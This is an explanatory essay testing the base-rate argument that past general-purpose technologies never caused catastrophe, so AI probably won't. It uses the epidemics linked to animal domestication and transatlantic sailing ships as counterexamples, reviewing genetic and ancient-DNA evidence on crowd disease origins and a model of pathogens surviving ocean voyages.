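# Epidemics from Animal Domestication and Ocean Shipping in Base-Rate Arguments about AI Catastrophe

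## The argument that earlier technologies caused no catastrophe

Electricity, the printing press and the computer each changed whole economies, and none of them wiped out or devastated humanity. The no-catastrophe argument concludes that artificial intelligence (AI), as the next technology of this kind, probably won't either. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies. Their standard list goes back about eleven thousand years and also includes the domestication of animals and the three-masted sailing ship. Many historians link livestock to the origins of diseases such as measles and smallpox. Ships brought those diseases to the Americas after 1492, and most of the Indigenous population died.

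The argument uses a standard forecasting method that starts from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred among past cases of the same kind. An insurer estimating the chance that a house will burn down this year starts with the share of houses that burned in earlier years. The forecaster has to choose which past cases to count, and this set is called the reference class. The insurer could count all houses, only wooden houses, or only wooden houses on the same street. Different choices give different base rates, and the records alone don't determine which to use.

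Set out in steps, the no-catastrophe argument runs like this:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, or is becoming one.
2. No earlier general-purpose technology caused a catastrophe.
3. So the base rate of catastrophe in this class is zero or close to it, and anyone who expects one from AI needs strong evidence about AI in particular.

Whether step 2 is true depends on what "catastrophe" means. If it means human extinction, step 2 is true, but somewhat trivially, since nobody would be around to record an exception. If it means a mass-mortality catastrophe, an event that kills a large share of the world's people (1% within a decade is one threshold in use), step 2 is a historical claim that could be false. The epidemics matter only under this second definition, because measles and smallpox killed many people but did not cause human extinction.

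### Who makes the argument

The blogger Scott Alexander rejects this argument but gives its most concise wording in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023): "A hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them killed humanity." He was replying to an essay by the economist Tyler Cowen, which appeared that March on the blog Marginal Revolution and then in The Free Press.

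Cowen (2023) argues instead, in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, that nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era foresaw what would follow. He concludes that the right response to predictions of AI doom is "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He uses history as evidence that people predict badly, and does not count cases or give a base rate.

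Alexander said he had trouble finding the strong version of Cowen's case, and he drafted three candidates himself. The line about a hundred inventions comes from one of these, which holds that things that kill humanity are so rare that only a strong affirmative argument should move anyone off a very low estimate. The line is therefore not a claim Cowen made, nor does it express the view of Alexander, who estimated a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction.

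His rebuttal begins by imagining an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching Earth. No such ship has killed anyone, because none has come, and he thinks it would be odd to find that comforting. Then he picks a different reference class. About a dozen times, he writes, a more intelligent species has succeeded an older one in the human lineage and each time wiped it out, which gives a base rate of about 100%. The palaeontology is rough, since nobody knows how most of those species ended, but it is good enough to show how easily a rival class produces the opposite answer. He calls the exchange "reference class tennis" and concludes that anyone who offers a base rate must argue for that class over the others.

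Anyone who cites the epidemics must also justify the choice of reference class. Adding the epidemics to the record corrects the count of catastrophes caused by past technologies, but it doesn't show that technologies are the right class for AI.

*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* makes the inference in earnest. It argues that the base rate for human extinction is zero and that forecasts should begin from base rates, so any estimate of the existential threat from technology "ought to start from zero". It also grants that this is only mild comfort, because the past is a limited guide to the future. Its reference class is the whole human past, which is wider than any list of inventions, and the outcome it considers is extinction. The epidemics did not cause human extinction, so they do not change the base rate of zero.

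A weaker, related argument is common in policy debate. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the Washington think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), presents AI as a continuation of earlier innovation, including general-purpose technologies. On that ground it rejects the case for stringent regulation and the idea that the world is entering dangerous and uncharted waters. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise describe AI as a "normal technology". Such claims of continuity support step 1, but they are reassuring only if the earlier technologies were safe, which is a question for step 2.

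### What counts as a general-purpose technology

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg launched research on general-purpose technologies in the 1990s. The definition and the long historical list come from Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, in *Economic Transformations* (2005), a book on growth over the last ten thousand years. A technology belongs to their class if it meets four criteria:

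- it is a single, recognisable generic technology;
- it has much scope for improvement at first, and eventually comes into wide use across the economy;
- it has many different uses;
- it has many spillover effects, meaning that it changes what people can do in activities far from the one it began in.

"Technology" here means knowledge of how to make or do something of economic value, so it includes taming goats as well as the steam engine. The book has 24 entries, and the three that matter for the history of epidemics are in bold in the table.

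| Technology | Date | Technology | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Domestication of plants** | 9000–8000 BC | Railway | mid 19th century |
| **Domestication of animals** | 8500–7500 BC | Iron steamship | mid 19th century |
| Smelting of ore | 8000–7000 BC | Internal combustion engine | late 19th century |
| Wheel | 4000–3000 BC | Electricity | late 19th century |
| Writing | 3400–3200 BC | Motor vehicle | 20th century |
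| Bronze | 2800 BC | Airplane | 20th century |
| Iron | 1200 BC | Mass production | 20th century |
| Water wheel | early Middle Ages | Computer | 20th century |
| **Three-masted sailing ship** | 15th century | Lean production | 20th century |
| Printing | 16th century | Internet | 20th century |
| Steam engine | late 18th century | Biotechnology | 20th century |
| Factory system | late 18th century | Nanotechnology | 21st century |

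Some versions of the list have 26 entries because people later added money and AI. The original 24 also leave out spoken language, clothing and the mastery of fire, which came earlier and which everything else relies on.

In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (2018), Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey expanded their earlier definition to six criteria. One addition was that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes. They also insisted on defining the class by the features of the technology itself, not its effects on growth. This helps anyone estimating risk, because if the class included only inventions that turned out well for the economy, a record without catastrophes would be partly an artefact of the selection.

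Bekar and colleagues acknowledge that technologies lie on a continuum and that some will always almost qualify for the class. Lasers meet their criteria, yet the 2005 list omits them. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019), which adopts a slightly adapted form of the 2005 definition, notes that few people count nuclear weapons or nuclear power as general-purpose technologies, because their economic uses are too narrow. The class therefore leaves out the dangerous invention that most readers would name first. It also includes nanotechnology, which has had little time to do harm on any scale, since the 2005 book dated it to the 21st century and Bekar and colleagues still described it as emerging in 2018.

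The sailing ship is the most disputed of the three bold entries. The economic historian Joel Mokyr raised the problem early, in his review of *Economic Transformations* (Mokyr 2006). He observed that ships and printing presses each produce one final output, whereas electric power is an input to making countless other goods. He also asked why the list includes the wheel but not the pulley or the lever.

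Bekar and colleagues answered with two definitions. The narrower one requires many uses across most of the economy. The wider one, which they prefer, requires only wide use, and they class the ship under it. They cite its use for freight, passengers, messages, war and exploration. The trade the ship made affordable drew in joint-stock companies and marine insurance, and nothing else could do its work across oceans until the iron steamship. They also say it "enabled the institution of European colonialism" in the Americas and elsewhere, which they offer as evidence of how thoroughly it transformed societies. The economists who built the class thus already count remote political consequences among a technology's effects.

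AI's status as a general-purpose technology is less controversial. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) judges that AI is likely to be a distinct general-purpose technology and a new method of invention. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) sees AI as beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology. He concludes from the earlier cases that such technologies bring broad economic, military and political change, usually very gradually. He adds that AI could also prove to be a revolutionary technology, which would set it apart from most of the 24. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly argue that calling AI general-purpose is a much weaker claim than saying it will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They put the agricultural and industrial revolutions on a separate, higher level than electricity or the internal combustion engine.

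A defender of the no-catastrophe argument could exclude livestock and sailing ships by counting only later technologies. The IMF article, for example, draws its parallels from steam power, electricity and information technology, all of them later than 1750. Adopting the narrower definition might exclude only the ship. An economist with independent reasons could make either choice, but each shortens the record that was supposed to be reassuring. A forecaster who removes cases only after hearing about smallpox has chosen the remaining ones by their outcome.

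### The epidemics behind the bold entries

The challenge uses a few terms from the study of infectious disease. A zoonosis is an infection that passes from animals to people, such as rabies. Many zoonoses do not spread beyond the person the animal infected. A crowd disease, such as measles or smallpox, spreads from person to person and persists only in large populations, because it needs a steady supply of people who have not yet had it. Epidemiologists use R0 (pronounced "R nought") to measure how readily a disease spreads. R0 is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak can grow if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. A virgin-soil epidemic occurs in a population in which nobody alive has encountered the infection before, so adults have no more immunity from past exposure than infants do.

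On the familiar account, the bold entries form a causal chain. Farmers who domesticated animals lived beside their herds for thousands of years, and some of the animals' infections crossed over and adapted to people. The domestication of plants contributed by feeding towns large enough to sustain the new crowd diseases. Three-masted ships then carried the infections to the Americas, where they caused virgin-soil epidemics that rank among the deadliest known. If this account is right, the domestication of animals and the sailing ship are both closely linked to a mass-mortality catastrophe, which casts doubt on step 2.

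*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* offers a similar reading of history. It takes agriculture and industry as the relevant precedents and concludes that both harmed most of the people who lived through the change. According to the essay, farming brought more food but also some ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives, with infectious disease among the causes. This is net harm during a transition, which is a lower bar than catastrophe. The essay's broader survey of five technologies relies on ChatGPT's answers to a question that the author admits was leading. The author also acknowledges that the sample is tiny and that the differences between the cases could easily outweigh any base rate. That caution applies equally to people who find the same few cases reassuring.

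One disagreement is about whether the deaths should be attributed to the technologies at all. A virus caused the smallpox deaths, and the ships that carried it also carried soldiers and settlers who acted on their own plans. Cowen faces the same problem with the printing press, which spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and he calls it a moot point whether one can blame the press for them. In the same passage, he credits the press with enabling the scientific and industrial revolutions. If enabling an outcome is enough for credit, it seems it should also be enough for blame. A stricter standard would remove much of the credit as well.

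The other disagreement is about whether these epidemics are relevant to AI. A person could accept that ships caused millions of deaths and still think that fifteenth-century shipping is irrelevant to software, because software doesn't carry germs. That position is reasonable, but someone who holds it can't consistently cite bronze and the water wheel as reassurance about AI.

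## How far farming and livestock produced the crowd diseases

The chain from livestock to the American epidemics begins with farmers who caught infections from their animals, but an infection that dies out in the village never becomes an established human disease. Farming could therefore have helped to produce measles or smallpox both by exposing people to the germ and by feeding enough people to keep it spreading. The evidence about population size is much firmer than the evidence about animals, and it indicates that crops and cities mattered at least as much as herds.

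### How many people measles needs

Measles virus lives only in people, and those who recover are immune for life, so where measles is common, those still susceptible are mostly young children. In a population smaller than what epidemiologists call the critical community size, an infection dies out until someone brings it in again.

Measles needs a large population to persist because births must keep supplying new people for it to infect. Suppose a population has 30 births a year per 1,000 people, and measles takes two weeks to pass from one person to the next, which makes 26 generations of infection a year. A population of 100,000 has 3,000 births a year, or about 115 new susceptible people per generation. A village of 500 has 15 births a year, or about 0.6 per generation. Measles needs at least one new victim in every generation, so it would die out in the village even if the cases were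 spaced perfectly.

Measles can die out in the population of 100,000 despite a supply of 115, because it comes in waves. At an R0 of 15, a typical textbook value for measles, one case infects 15 others when nobody is immune, but only one other when a fifteenth of the population, about 7%, is susceptible. A large epidemic infects almost everyone it can and leaves the susceptible share far below 7%. Births add 3% of the population a year, so the share takes about two years to return to 7%. During that time each case infects fewer than one other person on average, and the number of cases keeps falling. A very large city still has some cases at the low point, but in a smaller place the last few patients recover without infecting anyone.

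The statistician Maurice Bartlett compared this reasoning with case reports from British and American cities in two papers, from 1957 and 1960. He defined a "fade-out" as three or more weeks with no new reported cases, a definition that *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles* (2007) also uses. Black's *Measles Endemicity in Insular Populations* (1966) says Bartlett expected fade-outs in any city with fewer than 250,000 to 300,000 inhabitants. *Urban Scaling of Health Outcomes*, a review of city size and health, puts his threshold at 300,000 to 400,000 and notes that it shifts with the birth rate.

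Cities are awkward places to look for fade-outs, because travellers can bring the virus back before anyone notices that it has gone. Black therefore turned to islands. He collected monthly measles reports from 19 island communities for the years 1949 to 1964. Ten of them give the pattern:

| Island community | Population | Months with measles |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 550,000 | 100% |
| Fiji | 346,000 | 64% |
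| Iceland | 160,000 | 61% |
| Samoa | 118,000 | 28% |
| French Polynesia | 75,000 | 8% |
| Guam | 63,000 | 80% |
| Tonga | 57,000 | 12% |
| Greenland | 28,000 | 24% |
| Niue | 4,700 | 5% |
| Falkland Islands | 2,500 | 0% |

Every community of fewer than 500,000 people had months without measles. Guam had far more measles than its size would suggest, which Black attributed to its transient military population and frequent flights to the mainland. Hawaii had even more travel, so measles could have died out there and been brought back by visitors too quickly to leave a gap in the record. Reporting was also incomplete. Fiji recorded only about 8% of the cases expected from its number of births, and some of its months without recorded measles may be months when nobody filed a report.

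Among seven communities of similar size, epidemics lasted longer where population density was lower. Black concluded that measles might die out in a closely settled community of more than 500,000 people but persist in a smaller, scattered one, though probably not in one of fewer than 200,000. Researchers still put the population needed to sustain measles at about 250,000 to 500,000, as Clark and Sinn (2026) do in *Three paradoxical paradigms of measles virus*.

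The population threshold for whooping cough to persist was between 150,000 and 250,000 in data from England and Wales before vaccination, according to *Estimating the Duration of Pertussis Immunity Using Epidemiological Signatures*. Chickenpox can persist among fewer than 1,000 people, because the virus lies dormant in people who have had it and can become infectious again decades later.

Black concluded from the islands he studied that measles in its present form could not be older than the river-valley civilisations of 5,000 to 6,000 years ago, because human groups of several hundred thousand did not exist before then. He thought it improbable that the virus had survived earlier by moving constantly from one small group to the next. When measles first reached the Americas it spread one area at a time, and some groups in northern Canada and Australasia had still not had it in the 1960s.

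Black's threshold limits how old measles "in its present form" can be, but it is weaker evidence about the age of the virus's ancestors. *What are pathogens, and what have they done to and for us?* (2017) objects to this kind of argument because pathogens can evolve fast. An ancestor of measles that spread more slowly, or that left weaker immunity, could have persisted in populations too small for the modern virus.

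Grain, and the governments and transport that moved it into cities, did most to raise populations above the threshold. Oxen helped by pulling ploughs. But a herding people with many cattle and no cities could have caught a cattle virus repeatedly and had it die out each time. Of the general-purpose technologies on the economists' list, the domestication of plants best explains how crowd diseases persisted.

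### The livestock thesis

The domestication of animals is supposed to explain where the germs came from. Jared Diamond made this idea famous in his book *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), and he returned to it with two colleagues a decade later. Wolfe, Dunavan and Diamond (2007), in *Origins of major human infectious diseases*, set out five stages by which an animal infection can become a human one:

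1. The microbe infects only animals.
2. People catch it from animals but don't pass it on, as with rabies.
3. People pass it on for a few rounds before the outbreak dies out, as with Ebola.
4. It spreads through long chains of people but also still circulates in animals, as with influenza A.
5. It infects only people, as with measles and smallpox.

Most microbes never reach the last stage. A microbe is more likely to cross to people when more animals are infected, contact is more frequent and the species is more closely related to humans. Chimpanzees are rare and seldom meet people, but they have given people several infections because they are close relatives. Cattle are distant relatives, but farmers kept large numbers of them and handled them every day.

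Wolfe and colleagues then selected 25 diseases that impose heavy burdens now or did in the past, 15 from temperate regions and 10 from the tropics. Ten of the temperate diseases were crowd diseases, and none of the tropical ones were. Eight of the 15 temperate diseases "probably or possibly" came from domestic animals: diphtheria, influenza A, measles, mumps, whooping cough, rotavirus, smallpox and tuberculosis. At most three of the 10 tropical diseases did.

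The word "possibly" in that count reflects considerable doubt. The article acknowledges that smallpox may have come from a rodent, and that many researchers already believed people had given tuberculosis to cattle. Pearce-Duvet (2006) had been more sceptical a year earlier in *The origin of human pathogens*, which examined the evolutionary family trees of several diseases commonly traced to livestock. A livestock origin had the best support for measles and whooping cough, though a wild source remained possible for both. The evidence could not settle whether smallpox and tuberculosis came from livestock.

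Pearce-Duvet proposed that farming changed human disease mainly by altering the environment. Farmers cleared land, came into contact with new wildlife and helped disease-carrying animals and insects to thrive. Their herds also gave wildlife infections a steady route to people. She argued that livestock often carried diseases that began elsewhere, and most of the genetic evidence since 2006 favours her view.

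### What the genomes show, disease by disease

Measles is the best case for the livestock thesis. Its closest relative was rinderpest, a cattle disease that vets have eradicated. Geneticists use a molecular clock to estimate when two such viruses separated, assuming that mutations build up at a measurable rate. If 0.06% of the sites in each lineage change each year, roughly the rate for measles, two viruses that differ at 1.2% of their sites shared an ancestor about ten years ago.

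Over long periods, the molecular clock tends to make splits look too recent. Natural selection removes many mutations that are visible in the short term, and a site that changes twice counts as only one difference. *Origin of measles virus* (Furuse, Suzuki and Oshitani, 2010) placed the split between measles and rinderpest in the 11th or 12th century CE. A more careful estimate the next year put it at about 899 CE.

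In *Measles virus and rinderpest virus divergence dated to the sixth century BCE*, Düx, Lequime and colleagues (2020) added much older evidence. They recovered a nearly complete measles genome from a lung that a Berlin museum had kept in formalin after the patient died in 1912. They also sequenced two strains from 1960 and used models that let the mutation rate vary over time. They estimated that the viruses split in 528 BCE, with a 95% range from 1174 BCE to 165 CE. The best estimate had moved by more than 1,600 years within a decade. Clark and Sinn still give the sixth century BCE in their review of April 2026.

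The split gives only the earliest possible date for human measles. All known human strains descend from an ancestor that lived in about 1880, so the genetic evidence alone would allow the virus to have jumped to people at any time between the split and then. The Persian physician Rhazes described measles in the 10th century, which narrows the range considerably. Düx and colleagues favour an early jump because several cities in Eurasia and North Africa first passed the critical community size around 300 BCE. They suggest that a cattle virus had occasionally infected people for centuries and became established once cities were big enough, by which time people had kept cattle for some seven thousand years.

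This fits both the genetics and the population threshold, but Düx and colleagues call it a working hypothesis. Most researchers accept that the virus passed from cattle to people, but nobody has formally shown it. Wild cattle or antelope may also have carried the ancestral virus. Proof would require measles RNA from ancient remains, which is hard to recover because RNA breaks down much faster than DNA.

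**Smallpox** fits the thesis much less well. The two closest known relatives of its virus are camelpox and taterapox, a virus of gerbils. People once took camelpox as a sign that smallpox came from domestic camels. Forni, Molteni and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of variola virus molecular evolution suggests an old origin*, estimated that the smallpox lineage separated from the ancestor of the other two viruses about 7,700 years ago, and that camelpox and taterapox separated from each other only about 3,800 years ago. If these dates are right, the smallpox lineage was already separate long before camelpox existed as a distinct virus. Forni and colleagues think the shared ancestor probably circulated in gerbils in Africa or the Middle East.

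The date when smallpox began infecting people is less certain. In *Diverse variola virus (smallpox) strains were widespread in northern Europe* (2020), Mühlemann and colleagues screened 1,867 human remains and found the virus in 13 northern Europeans, 11 of whom lived between about 600 and 1050 CE. They estimated that all known smallpox strains shared an ancestor about 1,700 years ago. Forni and colleagues started with the same mutation rate, corrected for its tendency to make old ancestors look too recent, and dated the shared ancestor to about 4,000 years ago. They place the virus's jump to people between roughly 8,000 and 4,000 years ago.

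Their older date would fit the pockmarks on some Egyptian mummies, including that of Ramses V, who died around 1150 BCE. But several diseases leave similar scars, and *Smallpox in Greece* (2025), a review of the historical evidence, notes that no molecular test has confirmed smallpox in these mummies. DNA has confirmed smallpox in medieval Europe. *Five centuries of consanguinity, isolation, health, and conflict in Las Gobas* (2024) reports a related strain from a medieval cemetery in northern Spain.

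**Tuberculosis** seems to have passed from people to cattle. The older account was that people caught it from cattle, since the cattle bacterium also infects humans. But the cattle strain lacks stretches of DNA that human strains still have. These bacteria hardly ever exchange genes, so a lineage that had lost the stretches could not have regained them, and the human strains can't descend from the cattle strain. *The Changing Disease-Scape in the Third Epidemiological Transition* (2010) reports that genomic evidence rules out that descent and that the human bacterium may be older. *Pandemic Legion History More Complex than Previously Thought* (Tournier, 2020) places the disease's association with people before farming, although molecular-clock estimates of the date vary widely. Tuberculosis can also lie dormant for decades, so it could survive without cities.

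**Influenza A** comes ultimately from wild birds. Domestic animals pass bird viruses on to people, and Wolfe and colleagues use influenza as their example of herds transmitting wildlife infections. No ancient genome dates its arrival in humans. Influenza is an RNA virus, like measles, and researchers searching ancient bones usually look only for DNA.

**Plague** is a disease of wild rodents, and its bacterium can persist among them without people. *Early Divergent Strains of Yersinia pestis in Eurasia 5,000 Years Ago* (2015), the first large search for prehistoric plague, found the bacterium in 7 of 101 Bronze Age people. These early strains lacked a gene that helps the bacterium survive in fleas, so it is unclear how they reached humans. *Analysis of 3800-year-old Yersinia pestis genomes suggests Bronze Age origin* (Spyrou, Tukhbatova and colleagues, 2018) describes genomes that suggest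 bubonic plague, the form that fleas spread efficiently, had appeared by about 3,800 years ago.

In 2025, researchers linked livestock to the early form of plague by finding it in a 4,000-year-old domestic sheep from Arkaim, a herding settlement on the Russian steppe. According to the Max Planck Society's *Pathogen discovered in 4,000-year-old sheep tooth* (2025), the plague genome from the sheep was almost identical to one from a person buried nearby. The herders had no grain stores to attract rats. The team thinks that sheep caught plague from a wild animal while grazing and that people caught it from the sheep, perhaps while butchering them.

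The wild source is still unknown. Neither sheep nor sick people can have been the main carriers, because nearly identical strains appeared at the same time thousands of kilometres apart, too far for either to have walked. The sheep supports the claim that herding exposed people to plague, but counts against the idea that plague began in livestock.

Diphtheria, one of the eight on the 2007 list, may also be older than herding. A large 2025 survey of ancient DNA found a possible case in a hunter-gatherer who lived in Russia more than 11,000 years ago, before the usual dates for the domestication of livestock. One uncertain detection doesn't establish where diphtheria came from, but it makes livestock a less obvious source.

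| Disease | Likely source | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles | Cattle, through a virus related to rinderpest | Split from rinderpest about 528 BCE; jump to people later | Fairly high for cattle, low for the date of the jump |
| Smallpox | A wild rodent | Before about 300 CE, perhaps more than 4,000 years ago | Moderate for rodents, low for the date |
| Tuberculosis | An older human strain, which later spread to cattle | Probably before farming | High that cattle were not the source, low for the date |
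| Influenza A | Wild birds, often through poultry and pigs | No genetic date | High for birds |
| Plague | Wild rodents, with sheep as one route | In people by about 5,500 years ago | High for rodents, moderate for the role of sheep |
| Whooping cough | Possibly a domestic mammal | Unknown | Low |
| Diphtheria | Unknown | Possibly more than 11,000 years ago | Low |

Measles has the strongest link to livestock of the crowd diseases in the table. Farming's clearest contribution to smallpox was the large human population.

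### What ancient DNA shows about herding

The survey that found the diphtheria case is also the broadest test of whether infections from animals became more common after people began to keep herds. In *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025) searched for pathogens in DNA from 1,313 people who lived over a span of about 37,000 years. About three quarters came from western Eurasia and most of the rest from central and northern Asia. Earlier projects had sequenced the DNA from teeth and bones to study human ancestry, but such samples also contain DNA from microbes that were in the person's blood or mouth, or that entered from the soil after burial.

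The team compared the sequences with a database of known microbes and kept matches that showed the chemical damage typical of ancient DNA. This gave 5,486 detections, 3,384 of them from species known to cause disease in people. Many of those species live harmlessly in most mouths, so a detection doesn't necessarily mean the person was sick. The researchers then grouped the microbes by their usual habitat and tracked how often each group appeared over time.

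Zoonotic infections first appeared about 6,500 years ago, turned up consistently from about 6,000 years ago, and peaked about 5,000 years ago, when herding peoples were spreading from the Eurasian steppe. The finds included 42 probable cases of plague, 25 of leptospirosis and 12 of yersiniosis, a gut infection that people often get from contaminated meat. The earliest leptospirosis case, from Neolithic Sweden, was caused by a species of bacteria that today lives mainly in cattle.

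DNA breaks down with age, but decay alone would not easily produce this result. If it had, bacteria from the mouth and soil and some infections that pass between people should also have become rarer in older samples, but they appear throughout the period. The hepatitis B virus, for example, was found in a Siberian who lived almost 10,000 years ago, well before farming reached the region.

Rare infections are easier to miss, though. If 2% of people in an earlier period carried a detectable zoonotic infection, researchers would have to test about 150 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sikora and colleagues accept that zoonotic infections probably occurred before 6,500 years ago. Some of the earliest they found were in hunter-gatherers, including one in Denmark who had yersiniosis about 6,400 years ago. Wild boar and deer also carry the bacterium that causes it, so this person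 could have caught it without any contact with livestock.

The method also misses some of the diseases that matter most here. It can't detect RNA viruses, such as measles and influenza. It found no tuberculosis, probably because the bacterium is scarce in most infected people's blood, and it couldn't reliably identify brucellosis, a common infection of sheep and goats. Separate evidence for brucellosis comes from an 8,000-year-old genome of the bacterium found in a sheep, which is about 1,500 years older than the survey's first zoonotic infections. Sikora and colleagues expect that RNA viruses emerged on much the same timetable as other zoonoses, because similar conditions favour both, but they have no direct data on them.

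The timing also doesn't isolate the effect of animals. Around 6,000 years ago, the people in the sample shift from mostly hunter-gatherers to mostly farmers and herders, and settlement, diet and travel changed along with the animals. The survey is good evidence that this whole way of life brought more zoonotic infections. It is much weaker evidence about the origin of crowd diseases, because plague, leptospirosis and yersiniosis can all persist in animals and don't need large human populations. Infections that live mainly in people became more frequent only from about 2,500 years ago, not long before the first cities grew large enough to sustain measles. The timing suggests a connection, but this group includes slow infections such as leprosy as well as fast ones.

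Sikora and colleagues also suggest that zoonotic epidemics reduced the population of Europe around 5,000 years ago and made room for migrants from the steppe. If so, herding would have contributed to mass deaths thousands of years before Columbus. This remains a hypothesis because the survey shows who carried plague and other infections, but not how many people died.

Ancient animal bones could show which way infections travelled between livestock and people. Runge, Light-Maka and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the zooarchaeological record across time and space for ancient pathogen DNA*, examined 346 bones and teeth from 34 Eurasian sites, choosing many that showed signs of disease. About 15% of the samples gave reliable traces of bacteria, and none gave traces of viruses. People slaughtered most farm animals before disease could kill them, cooked the meat and threw the bones out with the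 rubbish, where DNA decays quickly. For most diseases, the lack of pathogen genomes from ancient livestock is therefore weak evidence that livestock didn't carry them.

Studies of living species link domestication to shared infections but don't settle whether those infections passed mainly from animals to people or from people to animals. Morand, McIntyre and Baylis (2014), in *Domesticated animals and human infectious diseases of zoonotic origins*, found that the longer ago people domesticated a species, the more infections it shares with humans. This fits the livestock thesis, but it would also be expected if people had spent thousands of years infecting their animals. *What are pathogens, and what have they done to and for us?* argues that people gave domestic animals more diseases than they got from them. Weiss and Sankaran (2022), in *Emergence of epidemic diseases*, estimate that about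 60% of human infections have animal origins, and they stress wild species that live close to people, such as rats and bats.

Some infections that older accounts dated to the first farmers may also go back much further. *Many Neglected Tropical Diseases May Have Originated in the Paleolithic or Before* (Trueba and Dunthorn, 2012) reviews genetic evidence of this for several tropical diseases. Hunter-gatherers had plenty of infections, but these were kinds that can persist in small groups, either because they also live in animals or because they last for years in one person.

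### Why the Americas had so few crowd diseases

The livestock thesis is appealing in large part because the Americas had cities before 1492 but gave Europe no crowd disease comparable to measles or smallpox. Of the 25 diseases that Wolfe and colleagues studied, only Chagas disease, which insects spread, clearly began in the Americas. Eighteen certainly or probably began in the Old World, and the origins of the rest are uncertain.

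Their explanation is that people in the Americas had few herd animals to catch diseases from. Of the world's 14 major livestock mammals, 13 came from the Old World, including cattle, sheep, goats, pigs and horses. The exception was the llama, which is not known to have given people any disease. Llamas lived only in the Andes, and their owners did not milk them or keep them indoors.

This explanation is persuasive for measles, because without cattle nobody in the Americas could catch a cattle virus, however large the cities grew. It is much less persuasive for smallpox. If smallpox came from a wild rodent, a shortage of livestock can't explain why nothing like it arose in the Americas, which had plenty of rodents. Andean families also kept guinea pigs inside their houses for thousands of years. The count of 14 omits guinea pigs because it covers only large livestock.

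Population size may account for part of the difference. Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, is commonly estimated to have had about 200,000 people, fewer than are usually thought necessary to sustain measles. The surrounding Valley of Mexico held far more, and Black's work on scattered islanders suggests that a connected region might sustain an infection that one city could not. But several Old World regions had cities above the threshold from about 300 BCE, and trade linked many of them. Even if the chance of a successful jump from animals had been the same everywhere, Eurasia and North Africa would still have had more large populations in which a new infection could take hold, and more time for it to happen.

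The Americas may also have had crowd diseases that left no trace. An infection that needed several hundred thousand people to persist could have vanished when the population collapsed after 1492, and an RNA virus would be very hard to find in old bones. The difference in livestock is still a good explanation for the absence of measles. But it is one of several plausible causes of the general shortage of crowd diseases, and comparing just two hemispheres can't show how much each contributed.

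## How ships carried infections across oceans

The Americas had nothing like measles or smallpox before 1492, so both diseases had to arrive by sea. Measles needs a population of several hundred thousand to persist, and a ship held only dozens or hundreds of people, so any outbreak on board would end if the voyage lasted long enough. The infection could cross the ocean only if the ship arrived before the outbreak ended.

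In 1962 the historian Woodrow Borah wrote that regions such as the Americas and the Pacific received, within a few decades, the combined impact of every disease that could spread. Later historians found that the process took much longer. Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith (2024), in *Transoceanic pathogen transfer in the age of sail and steam*, simulated outbreaks on ships to find out why. Their results suggest that a ship sailing across the Atlantic could deliver measles or smallpox, but that a small ship usually would not.

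### Why a long voyage is an obstacle

Someone who catches measles goes through a latent period, when they can't yet infect anyone, and then an infectious period. After that they recover or die, and either way the virus needs a new host. Blackmore (2023), in *Rethinking the Columbian Exchange*, an earlier thesis version of the same work, gives these typical values:

| Disease | Latent period | Infectious period | Total in one person | R0 on land |
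|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days | 1.5 |
| Measles | 12 days | 8 days | 20 days | 15 |
| Smallpox | 12 days | 17.5 days | 29.5 days | 7 |

Columbus took 35 days to sail from the Canary Islands to the Bahamas in 1492. A sailor who caught measles just before departure would, on average, have stopped being infectious around day 20, so measles would normally have reached land only if at least one other person on board caught it. A smallpox infection lasts longer and would have come closer to lasting the whole voyage in one sailor. Influenza would have required a chain of at least seven people, even if each infected the next at the last possible moment.

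Doctors met the same obstacle when they tried to ship smallpox vaccine, a live virus, to the Americas. They dried it on silk or cotton, or sealed it in glass, but *Technological resources during the early dissemination of the smallpox vaccine* reports that it lost potency on long voyages, especially in hot climates. *The XIX century smallpox prevention in Naples and the risk of transmission* describes how the physician Francisco Xavier de Balmis took 22 orphans on the Spanish expedition of 1803–06 and vaccinated them one after another, each from the one before. Measles and smallpox crossed oceans only when a similar but unplanned chain of infections happened to last the voyage.

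### How the model works

Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith used a standard type of epidemic model, which sorts everyone on board into four groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and recovered. A simulated voyage goes like this:

1. The ship leaves port with exactly one infected person, who is at a random point in the latent period.
2. Infectious people infect susceptible ones at random moments, at an average rate that depends on the disease and the ship.
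3. Each infected person moves from exposed to infectious to recovered. Most take close to the average time, but a few take much longer.
4. The outbreak ends when nobody is exposed or infectious.

The estimated risk of introduction is the share of many simulated voyages in which the outbreak outlasts the voyage. The model has to include chance because so few people are involved. Even if each case infects two people on average, the first patient may infect nobody, and the outbreak then ends.

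Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith first simulated an invented virus, with a latent and an infectious period of five days each, on a ship of 100 people with no immunity. When R0 was below about 0.8, most outbreaks ended with the first patient, after about ten days. When it was above about 5, the virus usually swept through the ship and ran out of people to infect after 35 to 55 days. Outbreaks typically lasted longest at an R0 of about 2, because the virus spread through the ship slowly. A virus with an R0 of 8 was therefore almost certain to survive a voyage of up to 33 days, but a virus with an R0 of 2 was more likely to survive voyages of 40 days or more.

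Immunity lowers the number of people each case infects. If 5% of the people on board are susceptible, each case infects a twentieth of R0, the number it would infect if everyone were susceptible. Outbreaks generally last longer when more people are susceptible or more people are on board.

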